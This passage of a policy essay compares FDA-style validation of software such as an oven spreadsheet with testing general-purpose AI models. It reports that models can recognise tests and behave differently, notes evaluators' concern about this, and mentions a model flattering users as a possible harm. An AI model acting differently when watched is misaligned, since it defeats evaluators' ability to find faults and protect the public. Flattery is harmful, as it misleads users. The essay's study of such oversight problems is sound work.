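The FDA's method begins with intended use. The maker of the oven spreadsheet knows what it is for and can work out what happens if it fails. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list all its uses, let alone rate the risk of each. The developer can start from possible harms instead, as Feakins and colleagues propose, but has to decide which harms count. Clymer and colleagues concentrate on catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A model that flatters its users might damage many people's mental health without coming near that threshold, and a developer that rated only catastrophic risks would not test for it.

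Testing is easier for a company that builds a narrow product on a frontier model. For example, a device maker that uses a model to sort complaints knows the consequences of a mistake and can test for mistakes using past complaints. It could apply the FDA's method almost unchanged, as long as it did not treat the developer's system card as proof that the model suits its purpose.

The FDA could also rely on mature test methods. The correct average for the oven spreadsheet was 115, and anybody could check it. Nobody knows what score on a virology test shows that a model would help a real attacker, and OpenAI has said it has no definitive way to measure whether a model can work independently for long periods. Device makers could cut tests that decades of experience had shown to be useless, but AI developers have much less basis for deciding which tests to drop, so adopting the "least burdensome"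 principle now would be risky.

The last difference is the hardest to deal with. In 2025 and 2026 researchers and developers repeatedly found that AI models, unlike spreadsheets, can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently because of it, and METR raised this concern about Claude Opus 4.6. Under the FDA's approach, a good tester tries to create the conditions that trigger a fault, on the assumption that the fault will appear whenever those conditions arise. If a model misbehaves only when it does not recognise a test, the tester has to create a test that the model treats as real use. A longer script would not help, and neither would more exploratory testing if the model recognised it as a test.

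Developers therefore also need evidence from real use, such as from monitoring what their models do at work. They can collect some of it by letting staff use a model before the public does. But a model can do serious damage inside a company, so the SAFE AI Act's evaluators would test it before staff could use it.
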